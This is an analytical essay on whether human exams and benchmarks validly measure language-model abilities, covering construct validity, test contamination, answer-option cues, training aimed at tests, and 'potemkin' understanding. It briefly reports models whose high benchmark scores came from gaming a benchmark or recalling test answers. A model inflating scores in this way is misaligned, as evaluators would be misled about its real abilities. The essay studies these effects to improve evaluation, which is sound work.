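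To see why, suppose that an exam measures a trait equally well in people and models, and that job skill is the level of that trait. In each group, 80% of the variation in scores comes from the trait and the rest from error. If people average 50, our best estimate for a person who scores 90 is 50 + 0.8 × (90 − 50) = 82, because luck probably contributed to such a high score. The human line above gives this estimate. If models average 70, our best estimate for a model that scores 90 is 70 + 0.8 × (90 − 70) = 86, because a score of 90 is less exceptional among models and luck probably contributed less to it. The human line is therefore 4 points too low for models, even though the exam is invariant.

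If a test has strict invariance and the trait affects the outcome in the same way in both groups, one prediction line can be right for both only if they have the same average and spread of the trait, or if the test has no error. Both kinds of invariance can be absent, so Culpepper and colleagues overstate Millsap's result when they summarise it as showing that, if the groups' averages differ, the absence of one kind implies the presence of the other. Errors in measurement and prediction can even run in opposite directions. The mathematics part of the SAT understated Black students' level of the trait relative to White students', yet earlier studies had found that standardised tests predict higher college grades for ethnic minorities than those students go on to get.

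Luck alone can't explain a gap of 40 points, because models would then have to average 200 points below people. But there are at least two other explanations. Suppose people and models both average 50 on the exam. Perhaps models score 40 points higher than people with the same level of the trait, so the models' true average is only 10. Or perhaps the exam measures the trait correctly, but models have 40 points less job skill than people with the same level of it, because the job also needs abilities that models lack. In the first case the employer is wrong about the tested ability, and in the second about a related ability. Exam scores and job skill would be the same in both cases, so researchers would need other evidence to tell them apart, such as direct tests of the abilities that might be missing.

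### Three accounts of construct validity

All of this assumes that there is a trait for the exam to measure. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) compares three accounts of what would justify that assumption.

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955 that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a network of relations to other constructs and to behaviour. For example, we expect people who reason well to have good working memory and to be able to continue a number sequence. A reasoning test is valid if its scores have the relations that the network predicts. To validate a reasoning benchmark for models, researchers would test many models on several abilities. Reasoning scores should rise with working memory scores, but should be unrelated to emotional intelligence scores if reasoning and emotional intelligence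 are independent in the network.

Samuel Messick and later Michael Kane held that what is valid or invalid is a particular interpretation of a score, which someone has to support with an argument. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, lists the evidence that can go into it:

- whether the questions cover the subject
- whether test-takers reach their answers by the expected processes
- whether answers to different questions are related in the expected way
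- whether scores have the expected relations to other measures
- what follows from interpreting the scores in this way

On this account, an exam result might be good evidence that a model knows finance but poor evidence that it can advise clients, because the second claim needs more support.

Under a stricter condition that Borsboom and two colleagues set in 2004, a test is valid only if the trait it is meant to measure exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. To show that a reasoning test meets this condition for a model, someone would have to find something inside the model that deserves to be called reasoning and show that changing it changes the scores. This kind of work is slow even in people. Sühr and colleagues recount that psychologists proposed working memory in 1974 and were still gathering evidence in 1999 that it differs from short-term memory. Researchers who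 study models can experiment more freely, because they can change a model's internal numbers or its training data and test it again. But according to Freiesleben, they have so far mainly found mechanisms for narrow behaviour, such as adding numbers or recalling facts about Paris.

### Borrowing the human network

Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's account. He thinks Borsboom's condition commits researchers to claims about models' internals that they can't yet support. He also thinks it would be too strict to refuse to talk about models' abilities until researchers can support those claims, because such talk helps people predict what models will do. He finds Messick and Kane's account less useful at this stage because it gives little guidance on what reasoning is.

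He proposes starting with a network that psychologists have already tested on people, the one in the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory. It has a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and narrow tasks such as continuing a sequence at the bottom. Researchers would build a benchmark for each task, combine the results into a score for each ability, and check whether the abilities correlate across models as the theory predicts. Using the human theory would keep "reasoning" close to its ordinary meaning, so people who hear that a model reasons well would be less likely to draw the wrong conclusions.

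Freiesleben calls it "a non-trivial assumption" that abilities go together in models as they do in people. Researchers can use it as a hypothesis without assuming what is in question, because they can test it against the correlations among models. Some studies suggest that models can score very high on reasoning but very low on working memory, a combination that the human theory does not lead us to expect. Either a benchmark is faulty or these abilities are related differently in models. Freiesleben would often suspect the benchmark first, because researchers are still learning how to design good ones. But if they kept changing the benchmarks until the correlations matched the human pattern, the match would not be evidence that models resemble people. They would need to validate each benchmark on other grounds before looking at how the abilities correlate.

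Freiesleben also allows the other option, revising the network, and points out that this changes what "reasoning" means. If models that reason well don't also tend to have good working memory, someone who hears that a model reasons well can no longer infer that it will keep track of a long conversation. Researchers can use the human network to decide which related abilities to look for, but they need data from models to estimate how probable those abilities are.

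Even correlations that match the human pattern could have another cause. Sühr and colleagues point out that benchmark scores may correlate because models differ in size and amount of training data, and those differences may or may not amount to a difference in intelligence.

### Personality questionnaires

Sühr and colleagues (revised May 2026) take a stricter position than Freiesleben. They say that treating a model's result on a human test as a measure of the human trait, without first showing that the test works for models, is an "ontological error", a mistake about what kind of thing a score describes.

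Their own data come from a questionnaire with 60 statements about five personality traits. They gave it 100 times to GPT-4, set so that its answers could vary at random. One statement, about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things, is meant to measure open-mindedness. Among 470 people, its loading on that trait was 0.60, so the trait accounted for 0.60², or 36%, of the variation in their answers. For GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, so the trait accounted for about 6%. The researchers also had to leave out 18 statements because GPT-4 gave the same answer to them every time.

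This is weak evidence that personality tests fail for models in general. The comparison covers one statement and one model from 2023, and it is not a formal test of measurement invariance. It also compares differences between 470 people with random variation in one model's answers. If one person filled in the questionnaire 100 times, we wouldn't expect her answers to show the same pattern as those of 470 people. The researchers accept that treating one model as a population is debatable. Testing many models would be fairer, but they note that many of the roughly 4,500 models on one public leaderboard derive from a few originals.

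Contradictory answers are better evidence. Lin cites a study by Sühr and colleagues in which models could agree both that they were extroverts and that they were introverts. Questionnaires score opposite statements in reverse, so a model that answers 4 out of 5 to both gets a 4 and a 2, which average 3. In one human sample, the averages for the five traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so a model that agreed with everything could look like an ordinary person. In another study Lin describes, relabeling two options in a moral dilemma from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' choices. Newer models may be more consistent, but a score that depends on such labels doesn't measure a stable moral preference.

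A benchmark said to measure general intelligence may not measure the same trait even in two versions of one model. Sühr and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark with 1,763 questions on law but only 303 on chemistry. Suppose extra training raises a model's accuracy in law from 60% to 80% and lowers it in chemistry from 80% to 50%. Its combined accuracy would rise from 63% to 76%, but we wouldn't conclude that it had become more intelligent.

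### Predicting without a shared trait

An employer may not need to know what an exam measures. In the invented example, the line for models predicts their job skill as accurately as the human line predicts people's, so an employer who knew the line for models could use a human exam to choose one, even if models had nothing like the human trait. Whether a test measures the same trait in models as in people is also an empirical question. Lin describes the assumptions behind human tests of models as testable, and researchers can test them only by giving human tests to models. So the argument of Sühr and colleagues supports less than their title's call to stop using human tests on AI. It shows that researchers need evidence before they interpret the scores as human traits. Sühr and colleagues also accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking models trained on the same data.

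But finding the line for models requires observing both exam scores and job skill in enough of them. Sometimes there is no useful relation between the two. Sühr and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Jung and others, who concluded from models' behaviour on practical tasks that human questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality do not transfer to models. Even a good line may not hold for newer models if developers train them differently, just as a pass meant less in the earlier example when more candidates relied on recall.

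A line for job skill also gives no information about other outcomes. When a trait or a shared causal route connects many abilities, we can use one exam result to learn about abilities that nobody has checked. Without such a connection, researchers have to study each related ability separately, and the exam can replace a direct test only for the abilities they have already studied.

### How often benchmark developers address validity

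Developers often publish benchmarks without evidence that they measure what they are meant to measure. For *Measuring what Matters*, 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the papers presented evidence of construct validity, and the reviewers were generous about what counted, accepting, for example, one benchmark's developers' suggestion that its design captured users' intentions better. Although 78.2% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, nearly half of those definitions were contested.

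Fewer papers reported the comparisons that the accounts above call for. Of the papers, 35.2% compared their results with other benchmarks for similar abilities, as Cronbach and Meehl's approach would require, and 31.2% compared them with a more realistic setting. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Human baselines, which 32.4% included, show whether models score higher or lower than people, but not whether the scores mean the same thing for both.

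These figures are approximate because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and practice may have improved since 2024.

Of the benchmarks reviewed in *Measuring what Matters*, 38.2% took at least some of their questions from human exams or other existing sources. The paper gives the example of the AIME, an American mathematics competition that does not allow calculators, so its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. They can assume that people can also handle larger numbers, but the reviewers said models found these difficult, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles them.

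## Other ways a language model can reach the right answer

Exam scores could mean different things for models and people because models can reach right answers in ways that few people can. A candidate who had read every past paper and remembered most of them would be unusual, but a model trained on much of the public internet may have done something close to that. In the earlier calculation, a pass became weak evidence of a related ability once many test-takers relied on recall. Recall is one of at least five such ways to reach a right answer, and each undermines different conclusions.

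### Recall of the test

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It can happen without dishonesty when people copy questions from a published benchmark into forums and tutorials, and a program that gathers web pages for training collects the copies. Training then makes each next word in those copies more probable, and after enough copies the model can continue a question with its answer. Developers try to remove documents that share long strings of words with a benchmark, but this can miss paraphrases. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan told VentureBeat that even if the exact question is missing from the training text, something very close to it will be there.

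The most direct way to measure the effect is to write a new test that is equally hard. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* for GSM8K, a public benchmark of about 8,500 word problems for schoolchildren. They paid people to write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from a language model. When other people tried to pick the new problem out of a group of five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. People also solved about as many new problems in 15 minutes (4.36 on average) as old ones (4.07).

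Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems than on GSM8K, and the models more likely to generate GSM8K's text tended to lose more. But the leading models of 2024 did about equally well on both. Even Phi-2, a small model whose accuracy fell by 6%, solved more than half of the new problems. Recall had made some scores too high, but it couldn't account for most of the right answers.

Other estimates of the effect of contamination rest on stronger assumptions. *DCR* (2025) estimates how much a benchmark has contaminated a model and lowers the model's score accordingly. Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model, scored 59.5% on GSM8K with an estimated contamination of 36.1%, so its adjusted score was 59.5 × (1 − 0.361), or 38.0%. This discounts more than a third of the model's right answers, although it might have solved many of those problems without contamination. Altering the questions is a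 more direct check. In *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), the gap in logical errors between original and altered GSM8K questions was 6% for Gemma 2 2B and about 1% for GPT-4o, and two other small models did slightly better on the altered questions.

Researchers can also compare a model's results on questions published at different times. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Limited Reasoning Ability on Coding Problems*, Jo, Engelmann and Choi (2025) gave GPT-4o 1,191 programming puzzles from a popular website. Among the medium and hard puzzles, it did worse on the newer ones. When the researchers replaced one keyword with a synonym, it also failed 7% of the puzzles it had previously solved. The researchers concluded that its ability came from memorisation, which is more than these results show. Newer puzzles may be harder than older ones with the same label, and a model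 whose answers vary would fail some puzzles on a second attempt even with the original wording. A model that relied on the exact wording would also have failed far more than 7%.

Recall distorts test results more when a question is almost impossible to answer properly without inside information. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks based on real bugs in 12 public software projects. The model changes the code, and hidden tests check the result. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models could not reliably solve. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks, such as tests that required a function name that was not in the task description.

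GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the task description didn't specify. In its written reasoning, the model mentioned this setting and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. Each could reproduce the original programmer's fix or specific details of the task description for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and the research organisation Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. But we can't say how much of any model's score came from recall, because OpenAI didn't estimate it.

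OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where it found less contamination. It withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. By then, the best pass rate had reached 80.3%. If 27.4% of the tasks were broken, the lower of OpenAI's two counts, the top-scoring model must have passed broken tasks that made up at least 7.7% of the benchmark. It may not have done so by recalling the solutions, because some of the broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete fix would pass.

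The most recent evidence from medicine suggests that recall explains only a small part of high scores. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave 12 models only the answer options from medical exam questions and asked them to reconstruct the questions. The best model reconstructed 26.8% of them. Models were 7.4 percentage points more accurate, on average, on the questions they could reconstruct. Even if recall caused that whole difference, it would add only about 0.268 × 7.4, or 2 percentage points, to the best model's score. This estimate is rough because a model may have seen a question it can't reconstruct, or may use distinctive options to work out one it has never seen. But each model correctly answered between 56% and 71% of all the questions without being able to reconstruct them.

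When a model gets its score by recalling answers, this undermines even the conclusion that it would do as well on further questions from the same source. The other ways of reaching the right answer usually undermine only broader conclusions.

### Cues in the answer options

The wrong options in a multiple-choice question can reveal the right one. The examiner has to invent three or four plausible false statements, and someone who has read enough true statements of the same kind may be able to pick out the true one without reading the question.

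In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) tested whether language models could choose the right answer without seeing the question, using 11,990 questions from Ukraine's exam for appeal court candidates. One question asks what a person under 14 may do independently. The right option is to "perform minor everyday transactions", and one wrong option replaces "minor" with "various", which isn't the law's wording. Ovcharov removed the questions that Claude Haiku 4.5 could usually answer from the options alone, which left 8,128. GPT-5.6 still answered 51.5% of those correctly with the question hidden, about twice the 25% expected by chance.

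A high score with the question hidden can also come from habit. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2%, but it chose the first option 92% of the time, and the first option was right slightly more often than the others. Ovcharov therefore subtracted the score each model would have got from its habits alone. This left an advantage of 26.5 points for GPT-5.6 and 24.0 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and almost nothing for most weaker models. He also checked for recall by hiding a wrong option and asking models to reproduce it. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced it almost word for word in 8.6% of cases, but with the question hidden, it was no better at answering those items than the others.

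GPT-5.6 probably used knowledge of Ukrainian law to recognise the genuine provisions. A lawyer might be able to do the same, though Ovcharov didn't test any lawyers. So the model's blind score is evidence of legal knowledge, but not of the ability to find the provision relevant to a client's problem, which a lawyer has to do without a list of options.

Whether a model can answer from the options alone depends on how examiners write them. Ovcharov found that models did no better than chance on *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark of university law exams, with the question hidden, because the options were phrases such as "i and iii" that refer to statements in the question. With the question visible, GPT-5.2 scored 52.5% on a version with 16 options, where guessing would score about 6%.

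Nananukul and Kejriwal measured how much answer options help models by removing them from a multiple-choice test. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% when models had to write their own answers. Lucky guesses would explain only part of that drop, because models that knew 50.9% of the answers and guessed blindly among four options for the rest would have scored about 63% on the original test. People also find it easier to recognise an answer than to produce one, and the researchers had no human scores without the options, so the result doesn't show whether models rely on options more than people do. Models may also have lost some marks unfairly, because a question written for a list of options can have several defensible answers without them.

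It also matters whether a model reasons before or after it sees the answer options. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, found that large models that reasoned after seeing the options did significantly better than they did without options. When models could reason only before seeing them, multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to performance on other tasks. However, reasoning for longer doesn't seem to help models get much more out of the options. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025), much longer reasoning did not significantly improve the accuracy of three models that saw only the options.

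In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in 100 medical exam questions with "None of the other answers" and left the questions themselves unchanged. A clinician confirmed that this was now the right answer in 68 of them. All six models did worse when those 68 were changed. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, went from 63 right answers to 57, while Llama-3.3-70B went from 55 to 29. Bedi and colleagues argued that a system that really reasoned would have done equally well on both versions, because the medical content was the same.

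That argument is too strong. To choose "None of the other answers", a test-taker has to be confident that every other option is wrong, whereas the original version only required seeing that one was better than the rest. Doctors might also do worse on the changed questions, but the researchers didn't test any. The negative wording may have caused part of the fall, since *LEXam* found that models did markedly worse on negatively phrased questions. Still, these reasons alone can't easily explain why Llama-3.3-70B lost 26 answers out of 68. It had probably been choosing some right answers because they looked like the usual answers to such questions. DeepSeek-R1 lost far fewer, which suggests that reasoning training reduces this, though the researchers ran their tests in early 2025 and 68 questions is a small sample.

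### Answers that are common in text

A model can also get an answer right because the answer is the kind of text people often write. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, tested this with a simple code that moves each letter of a message a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely string of words, although decoding takes the same steps in both cases.

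We can see why from Bayes' rule, if we think of the model as weighing possible messages:

P(message | coded letters) ∝ P(coded letters | message) × P(message).

The first factor on the right is how well the message fits the letters, and the second is how common such a message is in text. Someone who decodes perfectly gives every wrong message a first factor of zero, so the second factor doesn't matter. But if a model decodes imperfectly, the right message might fit the letters only 100 times better than a wrong one. If the wrong one is 1,000 times more common, the model will rate it 10 times more probable. GPT-4 made errors of this kind, such as decoding "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as a fluent sentence about not being prepared for the apocalypse.

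That failure involved a shift of 12 letters, and GPT-4 had decoded the same sentence correctly with a shift of 13. People on internet forums have long used a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, and it is over 100 times more common in online text than a shift of 12. GPT-4 could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, which is how people convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it got the wrong answer when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31. A person who can do one version of either task can almost always do the other. GPT-4's success on the common version was poor evidence that it would succeed on the rare one, and exams consist largely of common versions.

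Models that reason step by step are less sensitive to this. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) used the same codes to separate difficulty from familiarity, which is possible because the shifts that need the most steps are not the rarest. It found signs of genuine reasoning alongside memorisation. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reported that o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, was 99.9% accurate at forming acronyms from the second letters of words and 100% accurate with first letters. But its accuracy at decoding ranged from 92% for the most likely messages to 47% for the least likely, and it generally needed longer reasoning for unlikely ones.

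These results come from a preview version of o1, and current models may have much smaller gaps. A model that writes and runs a short program to shift the letters would have no gap. The effect probably matters most where a model cannot check its work mechanically. For example, a doctor who uses a model for diagnosis might worry that it will prefer a common disease when the symptoms point to a rare one. Doctors rightly consider how common a disease is, but the model may be influenced by how often people write about it.

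### Training aimed at the test

Reward training, in which a program checks a model's answers to practice problems, gives the model far more practice than any human candidate could get. None of the problems has to come from the test. To prepare a model for a benchmark of software bugs, a developer can train it on thousands of similar tasks built from other bugs in public projects, and a search for copied questions would find nothing.

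Practice like this can teach useful skills, as it does for people. But an examiner usually hopes that the questions are a fair sample of a whole subject. If a model has practised mainly on problems like those in the exam, it will score higher than it would on the rest of the subject, just as Koretz's American pupils did better on whichever test their teachers were preparing them for. For example, Zhang and colleagues found that many little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard did much worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and concluded that their high scores came mainly from gaming the benchmark.

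Reward training can also raise a score without teaching the model much. Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained a Qwen mathematics model with rewards given at random. Its score on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with 29 when the rewards went to correct answers. Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so they must have brought out something the model had already learned. Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that Qwen models could complete the text of many of those 500 problems from the opening words. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only accurate rewards produced steady improvement.

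This evidence covers one family of models and one popular test. Other evidence suggests that reward training improves more than test technique. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* reports that using rewards to train models to reason improved their accuracy on complete questions more than their accuracy when shown only the options. If the models had mainly been learning to exploit the options, we would expect both to rise by similar amounts.

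It is hard to measure how much training on similar problems raises a model's score, because developers rarely publish the problems they train on. An employer can find out that a candidate took a six-week revision course and give her marks slightly less weight, but someone who reads a model's score usually doesn't know whether the model was trained on ten similar problems or ten million.

### Missing groundwork

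Ernest Davis argued that exams leave out whatever all people share, and he gave VentureBeat the example of zoology. Every student knows that an animal is born, lives for a while and dies, so zoology exams don't cover it, but someone who didn't know it couldn't run a barnyard. According to the same article, people also build up their skills in layers, and exams don't test the lower layers thoroughly. A language model may reach the right answers without those lower layers.

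The zoology example no longer works as a criticism of models, because they can explain the life and death of animals at length. People write about these things often enough for a model to learn them from text. A model is more likely to lack the groundwork for tasks people do so easily that they seldom write down how.

Counting may be an example. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, gave 205 models a string of identical items, such as the letter "a" repeated with commas in between, and asked how many there were. For each model, they found the longest string it could usually count exactly. This limit had a median of 50 items and a maximum of 627. Accuracy usually stayed near 100% up to a model's limit and then collapsed. Among 77 models that can answer with or without step-by-step reasoning, the median change in the limit from turning reasoning on was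 zero, although reasoning used about 224 times as much text.

One leading model could count up to 89 items when they were separated by commas, but only up to 19 when they were separated by section signs (§). A person who can count items with one separator can count them with the other, so the model doesn't seem to have the same general ability to count. Exams for adults wouldn't reveal this, because they don't ask anyone to count a row of identical letters.

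The practical importance of the result is less certain. A model that can run a program can count the string with one line of code. The two models that Dai and Fan asked to copy such strings also failed after a few hundred items, so part of the difficulty may be reading long repetitive text. The researchers also say they have not shown that a model must count well to do long tasks. A basic skill matters only if a job needs it, but an employer who has never had to check whether an accountant can count is unlikely to check whether a model can.

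### Why recall cannot explain everything

A model is far too small to store its training text. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 8 billion adjustable internal numbers, on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris et al., 2025) estimates that models of a similar design can store about 3.6 bits per internal number. Llama 3.1 8B could therefore store about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per token of training text. English text needs a few bits per token even after good compression, so the model could store well under 1% of its training text.

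Training rewards the model for predicting all of that text, so it has to find patterns that apply to many passages at once. A method for adding numbers takes up much less room than every sum on the internet. For the same reason, a pupil finds it easier to learn to carry a digit than to memorise 8,100 answers. Zhang and colleagues found some evidence for this in models made by Mistral, a French company. The smaller models did worse on the new arithmetic problems, but the largest did not. Mistral is unlikely to have protected only its largest model from contamination, so the researchers think that model had learned to solve such problems in general, whether or not it had seen the old ones.

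But this argument applies to the training text as a whole, and a particular benchmark may be an exception. If each GSM8K problem with its solution is 200 tokens long, and each token takes 3 bits to store, the whole benchmark takes about 5 million bits, less than one five-thousandth of the capacity of Llama 3.1 8B. A model can therefore learn general methods and also memorise a popular benchmark, especially if many websites have copied it.

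Success on new problems is better evidence, because a model can't recall an answer that nobody had written. The GSM1k results already showed such success in school arithmetic. Models have since solved problems from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, which were new when the models attempted them. By September 2026, they had also solved some open problems in the FrontierMath Erdős set, which Epoch AI assembled from questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Neither recall nor format cues can explain a correct solution to an open problem, because it has no known answer and no options to choose from.

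We need to be sure that the problem was really open. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who maintains a website of these problems, replied that the model had found the solutions in published papers he hadn't known about. Finding those papers was useful, but it was evidence that the model could search, not that it could prove theorems.

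Researchers have also looked for general methods inside models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same features (patterns of internal activity that stand for particular ideas) were active in all three languages. Features for smallness and for opposites activated a feature for largeness, and separate features then selected the language of the answer. If the model had memorised a list of opposites for each language, we would not expect the three languages to share so many features.

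Dai and Fan found something similar for numbers in six models whose weights are public. Shortly before a model answered, the number appeared in the same part of its internal activity whether it was counting items, copying a number or looking one up. When the researchers replaced the internal activity for the last few items in a string with activity from another string, the model continued from the other string's count. The same kind of replacement changed where a model took an object to be when it was tracking the object's movements. These models seem to reuse some internal parts for quite different tasks, as we would expect if a shared causal route connected those tasks. But the researchers tested only a few narrow tasks, which are very different from the work of a lawyer or an analyst.

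### General methods that are not human methods

Recall now matters mainly on old public tests, where it seems to explain only a small part of the best models' scores. Dependence on common answers has weakened since GPT-4, at least on tasks a model can work through in steps. Format cues still matter on any test with self-contained options, and Ovcharov found that the strongest models exploited them most. Aimed training and missing groundwork are the most serious problems for current models, because they can affect a test even if every question is new and has no options. A model may have practised on thousands of olympiad problems before seeing the 2026 ones, and solving those isn't evidence of abilities that olympiad problems don't require.

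Ruling out recall therefore shows that a model has some method that works on new questions, but not that it uses the same method as people. An employer's expectations about related abilities depend on the method being the same. Suppose a person and a model solve the same new problem. The person's method also works on ten other kinds of problem, while the model's works on three of those and on seven others that no person would attempt. Their success is equally good evidence that each can solve more problems like it, but anyone who expected the model to solve all ten kinds would be wrong about seven of them.

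Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimates the total, another computes its last digit, 5, from the final 6 and 9, and together they give 95. This method is general, since the same features are active when the model adds in very different contexts, such as working out the year of a journal volume. Children learn a different method in school, where they add the units, carry 1 and add the tens. A child who has learned to carry can add much longer numbers by repeating the same step, but *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* reports that models make more arithmetic errors as the numbers get larger.

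## From explaining a concept to using it

When a pupil explains that a haiku has three lines of five, seven and five syllables, his teacher expects that he can also recognise one, write one and fill in a missing word, so she doesn't test him on a hundred poems. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked what justifies this expectation for people and whether it is justified for language models.

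Mancoridis and colleagues begin with a failure by GPT-4o. The model correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyming scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. Asked to complete the third line of a poem whose first line ended in "out", it chose "soft". When the researchers then asked whether the two words rhyme, it seemed to recognise that they don't. They call such failures potemkins, after Potemkin villages, which were façades made to look like real settlements.

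### Why a few questions are enough for people

Mancoridis and colleagues treat a concept as a rule that sorts cases. An interpretation of "haiku" is a function f that assigns 1 to texts it classifies as haikus and 0 to all others. One interpretation, f*, is correct. F_h is the set of interpretations people could have, so every interpretation in F_h other than f* is a way a person could misunderstand the concept. F_l is the corresponding set for language models.

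A keystone set S is a smallest set of cases such that if a person's interpretation f of a concept agrees with the correct interpretation f* on every case in S, then f = f*. Anyone who misunderstands the concept therefore gets at least one keystone question wrong.

Suppose that people misunderstand haiku in only two ways. Some think the middle line has eight syllables, and others think any three lines with 17 syllables in total will do. An examiner has five poems and asks whether each is a haiku:

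| Interpretation | 5-7-5, about a frog | 5-8-5 | 7-5-5 | 5-7-5, about a tax return | 4-7-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rule | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Middle line has eight syllables | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Any three lines with 17 syllables | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Erratic pattern | yes | no | no | no | yes |

The frog poem and the 7-5-5 poem form a keystone set. Anyone who expects eight syllables in the middle line will reject the frog poem, and anyone who checks only for a total of 17 syllables will accept the 7-5-5 poem. A person who gets both right must have the correct rule, so the examiner can skip the other three poems. The erratic pattern in the last row also includes the right answers for both, but in it a haiku about a tax return is rejected and a poem with a missing syllable is accepted. If a model answered this way, those two poems would be potemkins.

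Two questions are enough because people's misunderstandings are few and structured. If people have m wrong interpretations, an examiner needs at most m questions, since each wrong interpretation gives a wrong answer to at least one question, and asking that question exposes it. If every pattern of answers were possible, the five poems would allow 2⁵ = 32 interpretations. For each poem, one of these would differ from the correct rule on that poem alone, so the examiner would have to ask about all five. Correct answers to only the two keystone questions would leave 2³ = 8 interpretations, seven of them wrong.

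### When the same questions work for models

Mancoridis and colleagues show that keystone questions are a valid test of models if F_l = F_h. Their abstract makes a stronger claim, that tests designed for people are valid only if models misunderstand concepts as people do. This doesn't follow. Suppose that the only mistake open to models is to think that every line of a haiku has seven syllables. Neither group of people in the example makes that mistake, so F_l and F_h differ, but the frog poem would expose it. Keystone questions are valid for models under a weaker condition:

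if f is in F_l and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

The keystone questions can therefore still test whether a model understands a concept, even if models misunderstand it in ways that no person does, as long as each of those misunderstandings leads to a wrong answer.

The paper defines F_l as the interpretations open to any possible language model. That makes even the weaker condition almost impossible to meet, because someone could train a model to give nearly any pattern of answers. A more useful question is how often, among the models people actually use, those that pass then fail to use the concept. One potemkin shows that the keystone questions don't guarantee understanding, but an employer rarely needs a guarantee. If 99 of every 100 models that passed could use the concept reliably, passing would still be excellent evidence.

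The LessWrong post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that human exams don't guarantee understanding either. It says that students memorise definitions and pass without much understanding, and Feynman's Brazilian students seem to have done that. This doesn't refute the argument about keystone sets, because if some people can recite a definition they don't understand, the definition isn't a keystone set and the examiner needs more questions. But it does mean that only observation can show which questions are keystones for people. Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions because they "have faith" that people who can clearly define a haiku have understood it. The post has no data on how many people can give a clear definition without understanding it.

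### Seven models and 32 concepts

The experiment covered 12 literary techniques, nine concepts from game theory (the mathematics of strategic choice) and 11 psychological biases. Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define each concept, marked the 224 definitions themselves and judged 94.2% of them correct. They then gave the models three kinds of task that required using the concepts.

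In the first task, models classified examples. The researchers wrote some of the literary examples and took others from poetry competitions held after the models' training data ended. Economics PhD students wrote the examples for game theory. For the biases, models read 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. The right answer was the majority view of three psychologists. In the second task, models produced an example that met extra conditions, such as a slant rhyme about friendship that included dialogue and the word "gravity". In the third, they edited a text or a game so that it became, or stopped being, an example of the concept.

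The table gives the failure rates for concepts that a model had defined correctly:

| Task | Rate in the paper | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Generating | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% |

The first row has two figures because the researchers doubled the error rate for classification. Someone who guesses on yes-or-no questions gets half of them wrong, so doubling gives a guesser an error rate of 1. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, it gets (1 − k)/2 wrong, and doubling this gives 1 − k. The models therefore made as many errors as if they had known 45% of the answers and guessed the other 55%. The LessWrong post suggests that the doubling was meant to make the numbers look bigger, and halves all three rates. Halving is a mistake for generating and editing, where the researchers had not doubled the rates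 and the models failed 40% of the time.

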